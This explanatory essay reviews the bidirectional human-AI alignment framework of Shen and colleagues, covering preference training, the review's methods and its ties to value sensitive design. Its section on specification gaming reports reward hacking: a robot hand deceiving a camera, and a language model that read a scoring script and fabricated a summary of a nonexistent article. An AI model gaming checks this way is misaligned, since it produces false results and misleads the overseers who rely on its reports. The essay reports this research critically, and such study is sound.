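# Bidirectional human-AI alignment: the framework and its two directions

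## Alignment, preference training and mental models: the ideas needed first

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. Most alignment work changes the AI. Developers collect evidence of what people want and train the system until its behaviour fits. Bidirectional human-AI alignment is a wider framing that also counts people's adjustment to AI as alignment. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, based on a review of more than 400 papers. The framing draws on machine learning, which builds the systems, and human-computer interaction, which studies the people who use them.

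### What alignment means

Writers on alignment still quote a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in once it has started, he wrote, its users had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

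The less famous half of Wiener's article concerns people. He argued that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance, because criticism is useless once the machine has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and still lack the information he needs to know when to press it. Shen and colleagues quote Wiener's warning but unfortunately replace the clause about speed and missing information with an ellipsis, even though that clause best supports their case.

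The framework uses the definition of alignment in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023). Alignment is the overall problem of ensuring that an AI produces the outcomes that its creator or its user (or both) intends, without undesirable side effects for individuals, groups or society at large. Creators and users may intend different outcomes. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people talking, while its users want a quick answer. The definition also doesn't require that only the AI change, since retraining the system, writing a clearer request and designing a better screen could all bring about the intended outcome.

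### Training a language model on human preferences

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model fresh from this stage continues a text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage, supplied the name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

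Much of that difference comes from training on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic recipe at OpenAI, using the model GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them, with about 13,000 prompts in this set. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual form, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

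P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either one. If A scores 2 points higher, about 88 people in 100 should pick it. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushed the language model towards answers with higher scores. No human judged these answers, because the reward model replaced the contractors.

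The effect was large enough that contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But these preferences came from about 40 people, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by the researchers and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about equally well, which suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of the people who supplied its training data. This doesn't show that the rest of the world would agree, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group.

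Preference training is now one of three parts of what developers call post-training. Lambert lists instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference training, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer. He calls the reward in preference training "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for what people want and can differ from it.

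### When a system meets the goal and misses the point

Researchers call the result specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a goal without achieving the outcome its author intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

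Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. A stronger algorithm makes the problem worse because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Replacing the reward formula with human judgement helps, because people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, but the algorithm can still learn behaviour that only looks successful. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person watching thought it had succeeded.

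Language models do similar things. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted, and every leading model they tested did so in most of them. In one setting, the model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was summarising articles and found that one file was empty. It read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

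The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. In each pair, the later model gamed its task 32% to 170% more often. Explicit instructions not to exploit the task reduced the gaming but didn't eliminate it. The results show that the problem persists beyond the toy robots, but they don't estimate how often it happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately made the exploits easy to carry out and the models all predate May 2026.

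### People, computers and mental models

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the research field that studies and designs how people use computers. Its researchers watch people using a system, interview them, and run experiments that give different groups different versions of the same tool. They look at the person and the machine together, so they consider a program to have failed if it computes the right answer but leaves its user with the wrong idea.

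Terry and colleagues describe any use of a computer as a cycle in which the user provides input, the system processes it, and the user judges the output against her goals. AI changes the input. In a spreadsheet, the user picks an operation, such as sorting a column by date, and knows roughly what will happen. With an AI system, she can state the outcome she wants and the system determines the operations. This is much more convenient, but she no longer sees how the system processes her input.

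Instead of that view, she has a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and when it fails. Everybody has mental models of everyday devices, and they are often wrong. People who come home to a cold house sometimes set the thermostat far above the temperature they want because they think the room will warm up faster. With an ordinary on-off boiler it won't, since the setting only determines when the heating stops. The mistake is in the person's mental model, since the thermostat is working properly. An explanation would correct the mistake, and a better dial might too.

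It is harder to form an accurate mental model of an AI system than of a boiler. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so its output gives few hints about where it is unreliable. One user may trust everything it writes after a week of good answers, while another may dismiss the whole technology because a chatbot got a sum wrong in 2023. Even an accurate mental model goes out of date, because developers replace the system it describes.

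### The one-way, static picture

Shen and colleagues describe the usual view of alignment as static and unidirectional. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the same work, calls it a "static, one-way process". "One-way" means that only the AI changes, moving towards a target that people supply as example answers, rankings or written principles. "Static" means that the target stays the same after developers gather their data.

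The complaint about direction is easy to support. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reviews the dominant training methods: preference training with a reward model, a variant without one, and Constitutional AI, in which a model's feedback on answers follows a set of written principles. In all of them, alignment is something developers do to the model. Testing tends to follow the same pattern, with evaluators scoring the model's answers in isolation. A model can do very well on such a test even if its users can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

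The word "static" needs more qualification. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps indefinitely, using fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers. Companies also keep releasing new models, so the target changes from one round to the next. But every round assumes that people's wishes form independently of the AI, and there are reasons to doubt this. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying its users. It can earn that reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Another round of training would not detect the nudging, because the new data would record the nudged preferences as what people want. Shen and colleagues have such loops in mind when they ask for a dynamic view of alignment.

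Some HCI researchers have gone further and redefined alignment. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper about AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and act on a user's behalf), defines it as an ongoing process in which people and AI systems develop, maintain and repair a shared understanding. The paper still treats work on the model itself as necessary but "increasingly insufficient". Showing that people get better results when they adjust as well requires experiments, not just a new definition.

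### Two hundred complaints

Suppose a hospital administrator asks an AI assistant to sort 200 patient complaints by urgency. Most came in by email or web form, and thirty are scans of handwritten letters. She plans to handle the top twenty today. By urgency she means medical risk, but she doesn't say so because it seems obvious in a hospital.

In one version of the story, the assistant ranks complaints by how angry they sound. A man who writes in capitals, furious about parking charges, comes third. A woman who apologises for taking up anyone's time, and mentions chest pains since her tablets changed, comes 140th. Preference training could produce this ranking without anyone intending it. If raters with no medical background kept marking the angrier letters as more urgent, the reward model learned to score anger highly. The fix is to change the AI. The supplier can ask nurses to redo the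 comparisons, or the hospital can write medical risk into the assistant's standing instructions. Just telling the administrator about the fault would not help her much, since she would then have to sort all 200 complaints by hand.

In the other version, the assistant correctly ranks by medical risk but misreads handwriting. An elderly patient writes that he is short of breath. The assistant reads the last word as "bread" and puts his letter near the bottom, among the complaints about catering. The administrator spot-checks a dozen typed complaints, finds each one in a sensible place and concludes that the assistant reads as well as she does. Once she learns that it misreads handwriting, she can work around the problem without any change to the software, by reading the thirty scans herself and keeping the assistant's ranking for the other 170.

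Real repairs often don't fit neatly into one direction. The supplier could have the assistant flag every scan it reads with low confidence, which changes the AI in order to change what the administrator knows. The supplier could also improve the handwriting recognition, but it would still misread some letters, and the administrator would still need to know that.

Shen and colleagues treat both kinds of repair as alignment, in two directions. Aligning AI to humans means using human specifications and values to train, steer and customise AI, as the nurses do when they correct the ranking. Aligning humans to AI means helping people and societies understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI, as when the administrator learns which letters she has to read herself.

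## How the bidirectional framework was built from a review of 411 papers

Shen and colleagues drew the two directions from a literature review. They collected papers, labelled what each one was about, and grouped the labels into a framework. The choice of papers therefore limits what the framework can contain and what the team could later call neglected.

### From 34,213 records to 411 papers

The team followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting how many records reviewers found and how many they dropped at each step. They started with 34,213 records, nearly all from three online archives of computing research, and mostly from January 2019 to January 2024. The papers came from the main conferences in human-computer interaction (CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI), natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and machine learning (ICLR and NeurIPS). The list omits ICML, one of the largest machine-learning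 conferences.

Keyword screening cut the records to 2,136, about 6% of the total. Shen and colleagues write that a paper passed if its title or abstract contained at least one word from their list, or a variation of it. That is almost certainly not the whole rule, because the list includes "model", "algorithm" and "evaluate", and most machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of those. Presumably the team required some combination of words, but they don't give it, so another group couldn't expect to get the same 2,136 papers by rerunning the search.

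The team then read titles and abstracts and kept papers that could help answer at least one of six questions:

1. Which human values have researchers aligned AI models with?
2. How have they measured or modelled those values to guide development?
3. How have they built the values into AI?
4. How have studies improved people's understanding and evaluation of AI alignment?
5. How do designers build interfaces and interactions that help people and AI work together?
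6. How have developers adapted AI to groups with different values?

This step and a list of exclusions left 411 papers. Four of the six questions concern changes to the AI. The questions about understanding and interfaces admitted research on people, but none of the six is about how people's habits, skills or jobs change once they use AI. A team looking for evidence of human adaptation would probably have included a question about that.

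Thirteen people coded the 411 papers by picking out sentences that answered the six questions and giving each a short label. Hua Shen, the first author, coded every paper after reading its abstract and introduction. Twelve colleagues, split into an HCI team and a team for language processing and machine learning, each coded a share, so every paper had two readers. Shen then drafted the framework, and the others revised it with the project's advisers. To fill gaps, the team also went through papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and related work in psychology and social science. They added the category for AI regulation and policy from this later reading.

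Once the framework was final, two authors independently marked whether each paper covered each part of it. They report a joint probability of agreement of 0.78, meaning that the two gave the same answer 78% of the time. This sounds better than it may be, because the figure doesn't subtract the agreement that would occur by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

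If half the papers cover a topic, two coders who each mark half the papers at random will agree 50% of the time, and the observed agreement of 0.78 gives a middling kappa of 0.56. If only one paper in ten covers the topic, two coders who each mark 10% of papers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 0.78 would be worse than guessing. The framework has many narrow topics, so the correction for chance could be large, but Shen and colleagues don't report kappa. The 0.78 also measures only agreement on sorting papers into categories, not whether another team would have come up with the same categories.

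### What the exclusions remove

The review concentrates on text and large language models. Shen and colleagues excluded work on physical robots, self-driving cars, wearable devices, games, mobile interaction, speech, audio, video and pure computer vision. They also excluded research on accessibility, art and design, emotion, and traditional language tasks such as translation, and kept mainly to English.

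Many of the exclusions only remove irrelevant papers, since "alignment" also names several unrelated technical problems, such as matching sentences across languages. But other exclusions remove cases where people have to adjust to a machine. A driver has to learn when to take back control from an automated car, and a warehouse worker has to learn where a robot arm will swing next. The warehouse worker will probably learn this faster than an office worker learns the weaknesses of a chatbot, because the arm could injure him.

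The team also left out multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by acting together or against one another. They excluded self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself, because the resulting agents get too used to their training partners and do badly with people. That is a fair reason to drop the method from a review about humans, but the agents' trouble with people is also an example of an AI and a person failing to adapt to each other, which is the review's subject.

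The language restriction is also awkward, because Shen and colleagues want AI to align with the differing values of many individuals and groups, and a mainly English corpus is a narrow base for that. They expect the framework to extend to vision and robotics, but neither version of the work tests this. They acknowledge that both the papers and the team lean towards computing.

### Four research questions

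The finished framework has four research questions, two for each direction.

| Direction | Question | What the framework places there |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Ratings, rankings, written principles and conversation; values inferred from the options people discard; simulated feedback |
| Aligning AI to humans | How can developers integrate those values into AI? | Training data and training methods; prompting; customising for a person or group; evaluation; platforms |
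| Aligning humans to AI | How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? | AI literacy (the competencies needed to use and judge AI); explanations; trust and reliance; audits; corrected mental models |
| Aligning humans to AI | How do people and society change their behaviour and react to AI? | Working with AI as an assistant, partner or tutor; effects on decisions, creativity, privacy and jobs; regulation; ways to measure these effects |

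The hospital administrator with 200 complaints fits this table fairly well. Her unstated idea of urgency is a specification problem, and the nurses' corrected rankings are a way of integrating that idea into the assistant. She learns to critique the AI when she discovers that it misreads handwriting, and she changes her behaviour when she starts reading the thirty scans herself. The value categories behind the table's first row come from a psychological theory of basic human values, with additions for AI.

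Other cases fit less well. Prompts that steer a system's behaviour count as customising the AI, while tools that help people write better prompts count as human adaptation. Both involve a person learning to type a more useful request, so a study of prompting could be classified under either direction. The 2024 version's section on future research also puts interfaces that draw out people's values under aligning humans to AI. By the team's own definitions that looks like specification, since the person supplies the values and the AI uses them.

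The question about behaviour is also the broadest of the four. It covers a programmer who learns from an AI tutor, a worker who loses a job to automation and a government that passes a law. The programmer adapts to AI, but the worker may have had no chance to adapt. The framework groups these two cases because both are effects of AI on people.

### The reasons for a second direction

Shen and colleagues give two main reasons why changing the AI isn't enough. First, some harms appear only when people use a system. Second, using AI changes how people think and behave, which changes what they need from it. For the second point they cite a study by Li and colleagues, in which AI writing assistance changed people's perceptions of writing, their behaviour and their performance. A writing assistant designed for people who had never used one may therefore suit its regular users badly.

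Their example for the first reason comes from Shen's earlier work. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested visual explanations meant to show people how an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, reached its answer. The researchers reasoned that someone who understands how a program works should be better at predicting what it will do, including when it is wrong. They showed 150 online crowd workers images with the correct labels and asked them to pick the wrong label that the classifier had given. Some workers also saw the explanations, which reduced average accuracy by roughly 10%.

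The result is a good argument for testing explanations on the people who will read them. But the review overstates it by describing it as a finding about detecting AI errors in real-world use. The workers were given the correct label, knew the classifier had missed it, and had to guess how it had gone wrong. That is a useful test of understanding, but a different task from noticing a mistake during ordinary work. The study is also about computer vision, which the review's own exclusions would rule out on a strict reading.

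Explanations are one of the main tools for aligning humans to AI, but in this study an explanation made people worse at predicting the AI. So the study shows that people need a better understanding of the system and that one way of providing it failed. It doesn't show that people can reach that understanding, or that helping them do so works better than fixing the classifier. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the two directions deserve "equal emphasis" goes well beyond this evidence. The claim that the second direction deserves some emphasis is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the hospital example.

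### How the definition changed

In 2024, Shen and colleagues described the second direction, aligning humans to AI, as a field of research that "investigates human cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI" and thereby supports people as they deal with AI.

The September 2025 version of the position paper barely changes the definition of aligning AI to humans, but it rewrites the definition of aligning humans with AI. Under the new definition, aligning humans with AI "supports human agency", people's capacity to make their own choices and act on them. It should help people think critically when they use AI, collaborate with it effectively, and adapt society's approaches so that humanity gets the most benefit.

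The largest change is that the 2025 wording sets a goal, whereas the 2024 wording described a subject of study, so some adaptations to AI now count as failures. Suppose that after six months, an insurer's claims staff accept almost everything an AI recommends. Under the 2024 wording, research documenting this belongs in the second direction as a study of behavioural adaptation to AI, whether or not the adaptation is a good one. Under the 2025 wording, the staff have become less aligned because they have stopped thinking critically.

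The 2025 definition also changes what has to adapt. In the 2024 definition, people adapt to "AI advancements", as though these were outside human control, while in the 2025 definition they adapt "societal approaches", such as laws or working practices, and the measure of success is human benefit. A company that trained its workers to put up with a bad scheduling system could plausibly have claimed to meet the older definition, but that claim would be harder to make under the newer one.

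Replacing "to" with "with" supports the same shift. "Aligning humans to AI" suggests that the AI stays fixed and people adapt to it, which reasonably alarms some readers. "Aligning humans with AI" leaves open which side adapts. Shen and colleagues made the replacement in the formal definition and the abstract, but the 2025 text still uses both phrases, sometimes for the same thing.

Still, the revision changed less than the definition implies. The 2024 text already said that a bidirectional view gives people agency, including the power to spot and stop risky AI behaviour, so the revision only made the idea more prominent. The team lightly reworded the four research questions. The question about behaviour, for example, now asks how individuals and society "adapt their behaviors" instead of how they "make behavioral changes". The categories under it still include job losses and misinformation,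 which are hard to describe as support for human agency. The team rewrote the aim of the second direction but kept the same 411 papers, sorted as they had been under the old aim.

### The gaps the review reports

Shen and colleagues counted how many papers addressed each part of the framework. They present the counts in a chart and discuss them in comparative terms, such as "much less explored". They don't set a threshold below which a topic counts as neglected.

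On the AI side, most research uses explicit feedback, such as ratings and rankings. Fewer studies infer what people want from their behaviour or simulate their feedback. Researchers work less on customising a model during use than on training it beforehand, and they evaluate models automatically far more often than they involve people. Language-processing and machine-learning teams mostly collect numbers and text as training data. HCI researchers also collect sketches, gestures and location to understand the user, but few of these richer signals are used in AI development.

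On the human side, Shen and colleagues find plenty of research on explanations and on tools for working with AI. They find much less on:

- teaching people general skills for using and judging AI, as opposed to explaining one decision at a time;
- auditing AI against a wide range of ethical values;
- working with AI that equals or surpasses its users, since most studies cast the AI as a less capable assistant;
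- effects on society, including changes in social relationships and the public response to AI.

The findings on the AI side are fairly credible because the team searched many of the conferences where that research appears. The finding about people working with superior AI is also plausible, since studies in this period mostly used systems weaker than their users. The finding on society is weaker because economists, sociologists and educators publish largely in their own fields' venues, which the team didn't search. The six filtering questions didn't ask about social change either, so the review would probably have found few such studies even if many existed. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to AI literacy, since education researchers may have done work on it that a computing search would miss.

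The 2025 position paper repeats these gaps without a new search, so it describes what researchers had neglected by January 2024, more than a year and a half before it appeared. Shen and colleagues also call the whole second direction underexplored, which their own findings support only in part. They found enough research on explanations, trust and collaboration to fill a good share of the framework, though that research mostly was not called "alignment".

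### Workshops and later versions

The 2024 review led to a small series of meetings before it became a position paper. In spring 2025, the organisers presented the idea to both communities they wanted to connect.

In *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) proposed a special interest group at CHI, the main HCI conference, to map the emerging research and set goals for it. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop with the same name in the same week. In a paper also titled *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the workshop's organisers, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), described alignment as a process in which people and AI both adapt over time. But the techniques they listed, including reinforcement learning and interactive learning, were meant to let AI systems "evolve in response to real-world changes", so for that audience most of the work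 was still about changing the AI.

In a proposal for another workshop, the organisers report that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and that more than 100 people came to the CHI session, filling the room. These figures show interest in the topic rather than agreement with the framework. Later in 2025, Shen and colleagues published the revised paper in the position paper track of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Papers in that track argue for a view. This suits the work better than "systematic review" did, because the case for equal emphasis was more an argument than a finding.

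In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) next proposed a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026, held in Barcelona in April. It was planned for 30 to 50 people, with talks, posters and an exercise in which groups would draft short papers on the spot. The organizers complained that recent alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences had lacked an HCI perspective. They define bidirectional alignment as a continuous process of mutual adaptation, in which people "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems". This definition keeps the critical user of the 2025 one and emphasizes change over time more than either earlier definition did.

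The proposal also lists questions for participants, including how to measure bidirectional alignment technically and socially. The 2024 framework's category for evaluating how people work with AI included accuracy, workload, satisfaction and trust. The framework had no measure of whether a person and an AI had become better aligned with each other.

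## What the framework takes from value sensitive design and human-centered AI

HCI researchers had worked for years on much of what aligning humans to AI involves before Shen and colleagues called it a "novel concept" in 2024. The two HCI traditions that come closest to the framework are value sensitive design and human-centered AI. Value sensitive design is a method for bringing the values of all affected people into a technology. Human-centered AI is an approach to AI design that puts human control, needs and performance first.

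### Three investigations and two kinds of stakeholder

Batya Friedman and her collaborators have developed value sensitive design since the mid-1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) describes an approach that accounts for human values "throughout the design process", rather than checking a product's ethics after it is built. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists applications to browser privacy, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice, the legal reckoning after a war or a dictatorship.

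Value sensitive design's most useful distinction is between direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In the case of a medical records system, doctors are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. The Value Sensitive Design Lab also separates the values of the designers, the values a technology explicitly supports, and the values of its stakeholders. These can differ, for example when a chatbot prolongs a conversation with someone who only wants a quick answer.

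Value sensitive design involves three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers consider who is affected, which values are at stake, and how to trade one value against another. In the empirical investigation, researchers study the experiences of the people affected and the relevant laws and policies, according to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*. In the technical investigation, designers either examine which values an existing mechanism supports or build a mechanism to support a particular value. They move back and forth among the three, so an interview can lead them to revisit their definitions.

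The first case study by Friedman, Kahn and Borning was about cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team worked out what informed consent requires, including that people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. They then compared successive browsers from the 1990s and found that disclosure had improved, but that users still learned little about the harms and benefits of a particular cookie. They designed changes to the Mozilla browser that made cookies visible as they arrived. Changing the software so that its users could understand it involves both directions of Shen and colleagues' framework.

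Their second case shows why indirect stakeholders matter. A camera filmed a public plaza and sent live pictures to large screens in nearby offices, as a substitute for a window. Friedman's team surveyed 750 people as they crossed the plaza and later interviewed others. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men were concerned about the camera. A study of the office workers alone would probably have missed these concerns and found only that the workers enjoyed the view.

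Friedman and Hendry's book *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) presents 17 methods for this work, up from the 14 in the 2017 survey. Stakeholder analysis is first on the survey's list, and most of the other methods, such as interviews and scenarios, are ways to find out what stakeholders value.

### The complaints from the patients' side

In the example of the 200 hospital complaints, the administrator is a direct stakeholder, and so are the colleagues who answer letters in the order the assistant ranks them. The patients are indirect stakeholders because they don't use the assistant, but its ranking determines which of them hear back today. The nurses and doctors accused in the letters are also indirect stakeholders.

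In a conceptual investigation, the hospital would work out what each group could gain or lose. Ranking the letters by medical risk would be safer, but it could be unfair to a patient with a justified complaint about a rude receptionist, who might wait for months while new letters about chest pain are handled first. Privacy is also at stake, because the letters describe illnesses and the supplier's engineers may want to read them to improve the software.

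In an empirical investigation, researchers would talk to patients and might learn that most who write by hand are over 75, or that some seriously ill people apologise for writing and mention their worst symptom in the last line. They could also compare the assistant's ranking of typed and handwritten letters with a nurse's, and find the misread handwriting before anyone relied on the ranking.

In the technical investigation, the supplier could write the same complaint twice, once politely and once furiously, and check whether the two versions rank differently. Or it could start from the interests of patients who write by hand and add a rule that sends every doubtful scan to a person.

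Considering the patients makes one of the earlier repairs look worse. The administrator can work around the handwriting problem by reading the thirty scans herself, but this protects the patients only while she is at her desk. The colleague who covers her holiday may not know to do the same. The patients can't catch the mistake either, because nobody shows them the ranking. Perhaps the hospital should tell them that a machine sorts their letters. The administrator has little reason to think of this, since she already knows.

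### High automation with high control

Value sensitive design applies to any technology, whereas human-centered AI is about automation. The best-known advocate of human-centered AI is Ben Shneiderman, an HCI researcher at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he criticised the practice, which engineers began in the 1970s, of placing systems on a single scale of automation. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the computer doing everything and ignoring the person, so more automation on this scale always means less human control.

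Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes. A piano has high human control and little automation, while an airbag is the reverse because a driver has no time to approve its deployment. A digital camera has a lot of both, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer previews the picture, overrides any setting and decides when to take it. Shneiderman argued that designers should usually aim for this combination and that too much of either is dangerous. One of his examples of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, while the pilots fought a system that Boeing hadn't told them about.

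Designers can sometimes give users both automation and control, as with the camera, but not always, as with the airbag. The difficult cases are those where control is possible but takes the user a lot of time. If the administrator read all 200 letters, she would have complete control over the ranking, but the assistant would save her no time. Its designer can usefully work on how much control she gets for each minute of reading, for example by adding a short reason beside each rank, a warning on doubtful scans and the option to drag a letter up the list. Using these might take her ten minutes a day.

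The 2024 framework has a category for user control as a way to avoid serious AI failures, and the 2025 definition makes human agency the aim of the second direction. Both fit Shneiderman's position well. But agency requires more than the critical thinking in the 2025 definition, because spotting a mistake helps a person little if they can't override it.

### The 18 guidelines

Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft turned similar ideas into a checklist in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). They collected 168 design recommendations, then merged and tested them until they had 18. In one test, 49 design practitioners checked the guidelines against 20 popular products, including navigation apps, voice assistants and photo organisers.

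Amershi and colleagues group the guidelines by when they apply: at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. Grouping them by what they require the system to do makes the two directions of alignment easier to see.

| What the system should do | Guidelines, in short form |
|---|---|
| Inform the user | Make clear what it can do; make clear how well it does it; explain why it did what it did; show the consequences of the user's actions; announce changes |
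| Learn from the user | Remember recent interactions; learn from behaviour; encourage detailed feedback; update cautiously |
| Leave the user in control | Be easy to call up; be easy to dismiss; be easy to correct; offer global settings |
| Fit the situation | Act at a suitable time; show relevant information; match social norms; avoid reinforcing social biases; do less when in doubt |

Guidelines on informing the user help her adjust to the system, and guidelines on learning help the system adjust to her. The two also depend on each other. Suppose the administrator moves several angry letters about parking down the list, and the assistant learns from this to rank all angry letters lower, including one from a man whose heart tablets the pharmacy mixed up. If the assistant doesn't show her what her corrections did, her own feedback will have made her mental model of it wrong. An assistant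 that never learned would have been easier to understand but less useful.

The guidelines cover less than the second direction. All 18 are instructions to designers, so they don't cover laws, job losses or the teaching of AI literacy in schools. They are also mostly about users. The one on social biases clearly protects other people, but the hospital could fully follow most of the rest without considering its patients.

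Both traditions have had to adapt to systems that change or act by themselves. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel, in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021), pointed out that a system that keeps learning can drift away from the values its designers built in. They proposed extending value sensitive design over the system's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after release. The SPEAR position paper of 2026 similarly treats the alignment of AI agents as an ongoing process. Both proposals reflect the framework's view that developers can't finish alignment before release.

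### Acknowledged debts and resemblances

Shen and colleagues acknowledge the field of HCI more readily than the specific works. Their 2025 text describes the second direction as drawing on HCI and the social sciences, and several members of the team are HCI researchers. But the 2024 text, which has 243 references, doesn't cite any work on value sensitive design, anything by Shneiderman, or the 2019 guidelines. The main text of the 2025 version doesn't cite them either.

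This doesn't prove that the team ignored them. The review mainly covered papers from 2019 onwards, which leaves out the founding work on value sensitive design, and Shneiderman's article appeared in a journal, not at one of the conferences searched. The absence of the guidelines is harder to explain, since they appeared at CHI in 2019, within the review's period and list of venues. But the 2024 reference list is much shorter than the corpus of 411 papers, so the team may have coded the guidelines without citing them.

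The framework most closely resembles value sensitive design in its definition of "humans". Shen and colleagues include people who don't interact with AI but may be affected by it, which is almost exactly what Friedman means by indirect stakeholders. Without that choice, the framework would not cover the patients. When they list the groups that an AI might align with, they cite *Responsible AI systems* (2022), a conference paper by Deshpande and Sharp about who the stakeholders in AI are. They therefore credit stakeholder analysis, but not the tradition that made indirect stakeholders central to design.

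The framework's idea that people and technology change each other also has a counterpart in value sensitive design. "Co-evolution of technology and social structure" is the third of the 14 methods that Friedman, Hendry and Borning survey, and Shen and colleagues list "dynamic co-evolution" as a challenge for future research. But Shen and colleagues take the idea from work by Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues (2000) on living with socially intelligent agents, which they quote at length, so value sensitive design is only a parallel here.

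On mental models, the 2024 text cites *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), in which Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett explored ways of adjusting what people expect from an AI system. Amershi and Bennett also worked on the guidelines, and the citation supports the part of the framework that most resembles the guidelines on informing users.

Shen and colleagues could also have made more of Eric Gilbert's *HCC Is All You Need* (2024), which argues, starting with its full title, that the sensible kind of alignment "is just human-centered computing". The 2024 review cites it only in support of an interdisciplinary approach. The 2025 version drops the citation from the main text and thanks Gilbert in the acknowledgements for feedback on "human-centered insights". The citations show that Shen and colleagues drew on HCI in general. An influence from value sensitive design or from Shneiderman is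 plausible, given the team's background, but nothing in the text establishes it.

The framework would probably benefit from an explicit link to value sensitive design, whose practitioners have argued for years about problems the framework shares.

### Whose values, which values, and what to do when they conflict

Noëmi Manders-Huits made two of the main criticisms of value sensitive design in *What Values in Design?* (2011), arguing that it has no clear method for identifying stakeholders and no explicit ethical theory for settling trade-offs between values. Brey (2009), a philosopher of technology, had already placed the approach within computer science rather than ethics. The hospital ranking illustrates the problem with stakeholders, since it affects relatives, taxpayers, other hospitals and future patients. If almost everybody is an indirect stakeholder, the label doesn't help a designer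 choose whom to interview.

As rules of thumb, Friedman and her collaborators suggest that designers give priority to indirect stakeholders whom a technology affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman and Hendry add that designers should aim for progress, not perfection. This advice is sensible and deals with the taxpayers, but it leaves a harder problem. The designers decide who is strongly affected, and they are paid by the employer whose technology they are judging.

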